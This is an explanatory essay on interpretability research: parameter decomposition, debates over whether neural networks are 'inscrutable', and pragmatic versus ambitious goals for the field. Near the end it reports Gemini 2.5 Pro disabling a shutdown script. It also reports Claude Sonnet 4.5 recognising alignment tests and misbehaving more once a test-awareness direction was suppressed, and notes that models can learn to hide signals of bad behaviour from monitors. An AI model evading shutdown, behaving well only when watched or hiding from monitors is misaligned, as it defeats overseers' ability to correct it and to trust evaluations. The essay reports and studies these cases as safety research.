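The transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for the situation they were trained in, so a low loss in that situation is weak evidence that they copy what each MLP does. The parts can't do this as easily, because they have to add up to the original weights and work under many different masks.

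The parts also don't split into ever finer ones, unlike the features that Leask and colleagues found in larger autoencoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different count from the one that gave 9,972). Transcoders used nearly all their available features.

The decomposition was only partly reproduced when the researchers repeated the whole procedure from a different random start. They matched each part with its closest counterpart in the second decomposition, and the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.52 for the reading directions. Identical directions would score 1, and untrained parts score about 0.13. Transcoders trained one layer at a time scored 0.81, although those trained on the final output did no better than the parts. So behaviour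 on text rules out most ways of splitting a matrix but leaves more than one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole range of equally faithful sets of mechanisms rather than a single correct one.

### Decomposing only what one task needs

GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many weights as the decomposed model, and the method has many settings that need retuning for each new model. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition, which looks only for the parts of a model that process a chosen kind of text.

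Running the old method on only the target text doesn't work, because that text doesn't determine how a part acts on directions that never occur in it. Suppose the matrix is again the identity and every target input is a multiple of $(1, 0)$. A part with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 5)$ reproduces all the outputs correctly. But for the input $(0, 1)$, which never occurs in the target text, the same part outputs $(5, 0)$, so removing it would disrupt the model's behaviour on other text.

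Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore also train on ordinary text, where the remainder $\Delta$ is always fully on and does most of the computation. On target text, an adversarial search can weaken $\Delta$, so the rank-one parts must reproduce the output by themselves. Mechanisms that the target text never uses stay in $\Delta$ and don't need to be decomposed.

They tested this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that controls the look of web pages. The method found 1,638 parts, using about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these parts diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language tested. On English it mostly predicted "the". Many of the parts are also used for other kinds of text, so the researchers couldn't remove CSS alone by deleting all 1,638. But some parts are more specific, such as one that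 responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing parts like these made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

They also used a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two lines that Python programmers often write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 parts for these lines. Removing the parts specific to one line erased that completion and barely affected other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of parts without changing the reading directions. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", but still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated places.

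This is strong evidence that the parts are faithful, because training never rewarded anything like an exchange, and the researchers tried it only on these two pairs. But a memorised line of code is an easy case. A fact about the world may be stored in several places, and if the model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method could find one and leave the others in $\Delta$. Vigouroux and Sharkey also call their larger model, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, "tiny by frontier-model standards".

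### Using features to choose the parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice of split in a different way. Their activation-supported parameter decomposition, from September 2026, ties every part to a feature of the activations. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder finds which features are present in the residual stream, and part $c$ is on exactly when feature $c$ is. The parts then have to reproduce the output of the matrix:

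$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = 1 \text{ if feature } c \text{ is active, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Training minimises both the error in $\hat y$ and the error in rebuilding the activation from its features. Since the first error is measured at the matrix, the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, which makes the method easier to use on deep models. The tradeoff is that, unlike the adversarial method, it doesn't require the parts to add up to the matrix or to withstand arbitrary masks.

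Cao and colleagues applied it to Qwen-3-8B, a model with billions of weights, but decomposed only one of its matrices, the attention output matrix of layer 17. They also decomposed one MLP matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. To test whether the parts have recognisable roles, they showed a language model four passages that activate one part and a fifth that activates a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

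| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a set of weight parts | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial | 37% | 20% | 22% |

In the two larger models, the adversarial method did about as well as guessing. It also did poorly when Cao and colleagues removed parts from the Qwen matrix to suppress a chosen feature. With their own method, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. With the adversarial method, it was only 0.9 times as concentrated.

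Bushnaq and colleagues had reported much better results on a similar test with their own small model, where the parts were about as easy to recognise as transcoder features. Part of the gap could come from settings that don't suit larger models, since several need extensive tuning each time. The tests also favour the newer method, which learns its parts from recognisable features, and they don't check whether supposedly unneeded parts can be removed in any combination. The newer method may produce parts that are easier to label but less informative about how the matrix works.

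Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They used these parts to re-examine a circuit that other researchers had described in 2022. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", partly by detecting that "John" occurs twice. The decomposition recovered parts for the known steps, including one for repeated names, without any information about the circuit. One attention head helps rule out the repeated name, and removing one query part and one key part from its weights largely suppressed its attention to that name. Other parts were coarser than the circuit seems to require. For example, one represented "a token that follows a name", but a full explanation would need "the token that follows John".

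## Whether matrices are to blame for the opacity

Parameter decomposition tries to make a model's matrices readable after training. Some critics think developers should have built AI out of something else in the first place. They often call neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", a phrase associated with Yudkowsky. In a 2022 tweet, he doubted that "mortal humans" could align a system consisting of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers, which means giving it goals that people can rely on. The argument behind the phrase usually goes like this:

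1. Current AI systems are huge blocks of numbers that a training program has adjusted.
2. Nobody can understand such blocks.
3. Nobody should trust a powerful system that they can't understand.
4. So developers should look for a design that people can read.

The last step also needs the premise that a readable design with similar abilities exists. Without it, the first three lines are just as good an argument for not building such systems at all.

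### The best of the available designs

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that the missing premise is probably false. Every generally intelligent system that we know of, including animals, consists of a huge number of simple connected units. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn admits that this evidence isn't proof.

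Among systems of connected units, 1a3orn thinks matrices are the easiest to study. Neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and just measuring the strength of one synapse can be a massive undertaking. (A reader replied that nobody has tried to interpret an artificial network that works this way, because nobody knows how to program one.)

1a3orn then argues that the difficulty comes from what the network learns. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand at first, whatever its design. On this view, "inscrutable" describes our ignorance. An astronomer in 1600 could have complained about the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars while looking at Tycho Brahe's tables, which Kepler later used to find his laws.

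The claim about what networks learn can be partly tested by changing the structure while keeping the training text and the loss the same. The weight-sparse transformers came close to this test. Their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models with the same loss, so structure accounts for some of the difficulty. But the sparse models also consist of matrices. The dense ones were harder to read because training could spread a computation over any number of their weights. The sparse models also needed far more compute, which supports 1a3orn's doubts about finding a practical alternative.

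Readers of the post raised similar points. One agreed that there was probably no inherently readable alternative, but objected that networks' structure also makes them hard to interpret, citing superposition and "janky representations". Others wanted more modular designs, in which a system could keep its model of the world in one data structure and its goals in another. Even if both were unreadable, an investigator would know where to look for the goals.

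Another reader imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package and a giant list of facts. Changing the entry "Penguins live in Antarctica" to "Penguins live in Canada" would put penguins into its poems about Canada and remove them from those about Antarctica. Nobody knows whether such a program could match the real ChatGPT.

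Some critics objected that 1a3orn's position undermines itself. If researchers succeed in interpreting a network, they will have written its algorithm in a readable form, so a readable version must exist. Defenders of the post replied that a readable version can exist without anyone being able to find the algorithm in that form. The critics pointed to chess, where programmers wrote rules for judging positions by hand and had reasonable success before neural networks replaced those rules. The objection shows that the hope for a legible AI is coherent, but chess is a narrow game, so it is weak evidence that people could write a general system without first training a network.

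### A network rewritten as a tree

The same discussion suggests a thought experiment with decision trees. A decision tree is a program that applies one test after another until it reaches an answer, and people often regard small trees as the most readable kind of learned program. Any ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree. If matrices make the network opaque, the tree should be easier to understand.

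For the toy layer that computes the distance between two numbers, it is. The tree replaces the layer's two matrices with a single question, whether $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} x_1 - x_2 & \text{if } x_1 > x_2 \\ x_2 - x_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decision tree for one MLP layer of the original transformer has to test whether each of the 2,048 neurons receives a positive number, and each test is on a weighted sum of 512 numbers. Each path ends in a 512-by-512 matrix that gives the output, and the tree can have more than 10<sup>498</sup> such endpoints. The tree is far larger than the layer, and its tests are no easier to read than the neurons they came from.

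Softmax doesn't fit into a tree of this kind, but a different tree can replace a whole transformer, including its matrices. It branches on the first token, then the second, and so on, and stores a list of probabilities at the end of each path. Anyone could follow a path, since each step is a simple check, such as whether the third token is "cat". But like Ned Block's Blockhead, the tree needs a separate endpoint for every possible context. Each endpoint gives the probabilities that follow a text but doesn't explain them. An induction head applies one rule to every repeated name, while the tree would have a separate entry for each name in each context.

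Removing the matrices can make a system harder to understand because it can also remove the shared structure that an investigator hopes to find. Other formats may not be as bad, since ordinary code can reuse a rule by calling a function. The experiment also shows why finding an equivalent program isn't enough to interpret a network. As one participant in the 2023 discussion put it, researchers want the algorithm that training found.

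### Whether opacity was inevitable

In August 2025, people on the forum LessWrong returned to Yudkowsky's tweet and asked what the alternative would have been. A general system has to store facts such as that tyres are usually black unless they are muddy. If programmers wrote all these facts by hand, as the Cyc project tried to do, the code would be too long for anyone to understand. They could instead write a short, clear learning algorithm, but GPT-3 already had one.

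Replacing the matrices with a diagram of 175 billion unlabelled arrows wouldn't make the model easier to understand, and a system with only 175,000 numbers could hardly hold what an adult knows. A participant cited Shane Legg's 2006 result that a program that can predict complex sequences must itself be complex. But a complex thing can still be readable. Anyone can use a telephone directory, for example, even though it holds a great deal of information that no formula could shorten.

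Participants suggested several things that Yudkowsky might have wanted, including restrictions on how developers build a system, like those security engineers impose. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, but nobody can work out whether some programs downloaded from the internet will ever stop. The participant who made this argument also cited the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a very simple rule for producing sequences of numbers, and claimed that mathematicians could prove nothing about it. A reader pointed out that they have proved a good deal, though not the conjecture itself. The example still shows that simple rules can have consequences that are very hard to prove.

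Another suggestion was that only a system's goals need to be readable, while its knowledge of the world can stay opaque. A reader objected that strange beliefs can turn a known goal into strange behaviour. A machine whose goal is paperclips might do almost anything if it believed it lived in a simulation whose makers would reward it with real paperclips. Language models also have no separate part that holds their goals.

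A more modest hope was that the learning algorithm would store its concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. The argument about tyres doesn't refute this, because a library can be too large to read and still have a catalogue. Yudkowsky seems to have expected progress to come from elsewhere. He told Lex Fridman in an interview that he used to doubt "that just stacking more layers of transformers" would lead to general intelligence, and that GPT-4 had already gone past what he expected.

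### White boxes

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took nearly the opposite position in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They called neural networks "white boxes", because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them at almost no cost.

One critic compared having the weights without understanding them to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money, which the walker could take for free but doesn't know is there. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. It presents access as a reason for hope, and the slow pace of interpretability research as a reason to doubt that the understanding will come in time. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes treats the choice between "black box" and "white box" as a minor point.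 His main worries include competition between developers, which could lead to disaster even if control were technically easy.

The critics are right that people can see the numbers without knowing what they mean. But the white-box claim is also about training. Belrose explained that developers update a network's circuitry directly, which nobody can do with a brain. Gradient descent finds the weights to change, so developers can control behaviour they can measure even if they can't read the matrices. This works less well when outputs don't show whether a model is behaving as intended. For example, a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would score perfectly.

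### How much understanding is enough

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda compared interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Researchers have since disagreed about whether that goal is realistic and whether safety requires it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think mechanistic interpretability is the wrong goal. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A modern model takes up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can keep in their heads, perhaps a paragraph long. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a paragraph existed, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Shorter explanations also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

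This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but investigators usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the idea that AI reasoning follows processes people can grasp as an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend roughly that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The modular-addition network did contain such an explanation, but it had learned a task with a known formula.

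Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla that handled one task, and a small change in the task's format made their explanation work less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes a similar complaint, noting for instance that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, another kind of network. That is a real benefit, but more for designing models than for checking whether they are safe.

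Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons. They want to understand models well enough to detect and change traits such as honesty, and think this is possible without knowing the mechanism. They cite the finding that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also gave up on complete reverse-engineering, though it kept studying mechanisms where that seemed useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a related task with current models. Its main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0 percent on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers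 subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what was happening. The direction might have contained something that itself caused misbehaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt it.

Sometimes researchers didn't look inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else, Gemini always complied.

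Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affects performance. They are willing to leave the messy part unexplained, partly because they want research to pay off within about ten years and give special weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives in two to five.

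Four days later, Leo Gao, who had led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied with a defence of full understanding, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, while a proper debugger can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. His nearer goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1.

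A reader of Gao's essay called complete human understanding unattainable, because an AI inherits so much of the world's detail. Even a perfect answer to a single question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. Self-repair makes this harder, because other parts of the network compensate when a researcher removes one. This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but researchers can make an explanation much more reliable without proving it.

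Another reader gave a better reason to aim for deeper understanding. If developers use a simple signal of bad behaviour to correct a model, training also rewards the model for hiding the signal. Deeper understanding might let developers find and fix the cause instead. So the case for partial understanding is strongest when the model isn't learning to evade the method. Nanda has a similar worry about monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he described to Wiblin as convenient but "very fragile".

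Later replies continued the argument on both sides. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* tells researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. It also warns that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words can invent those thoughts. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a substitute task, the further it may drift from the real goal. Nanda and colleagues had already given an example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying.

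In *Intentional Design*, the company Goodfire wants to understand models for a different purpose. It hopes to predict what a piece of training data would teach a model, and to change that before the model learns it. This requires knowing what the model's parts mean and how training will alter them. Goodfire describes this as a long-term aim.
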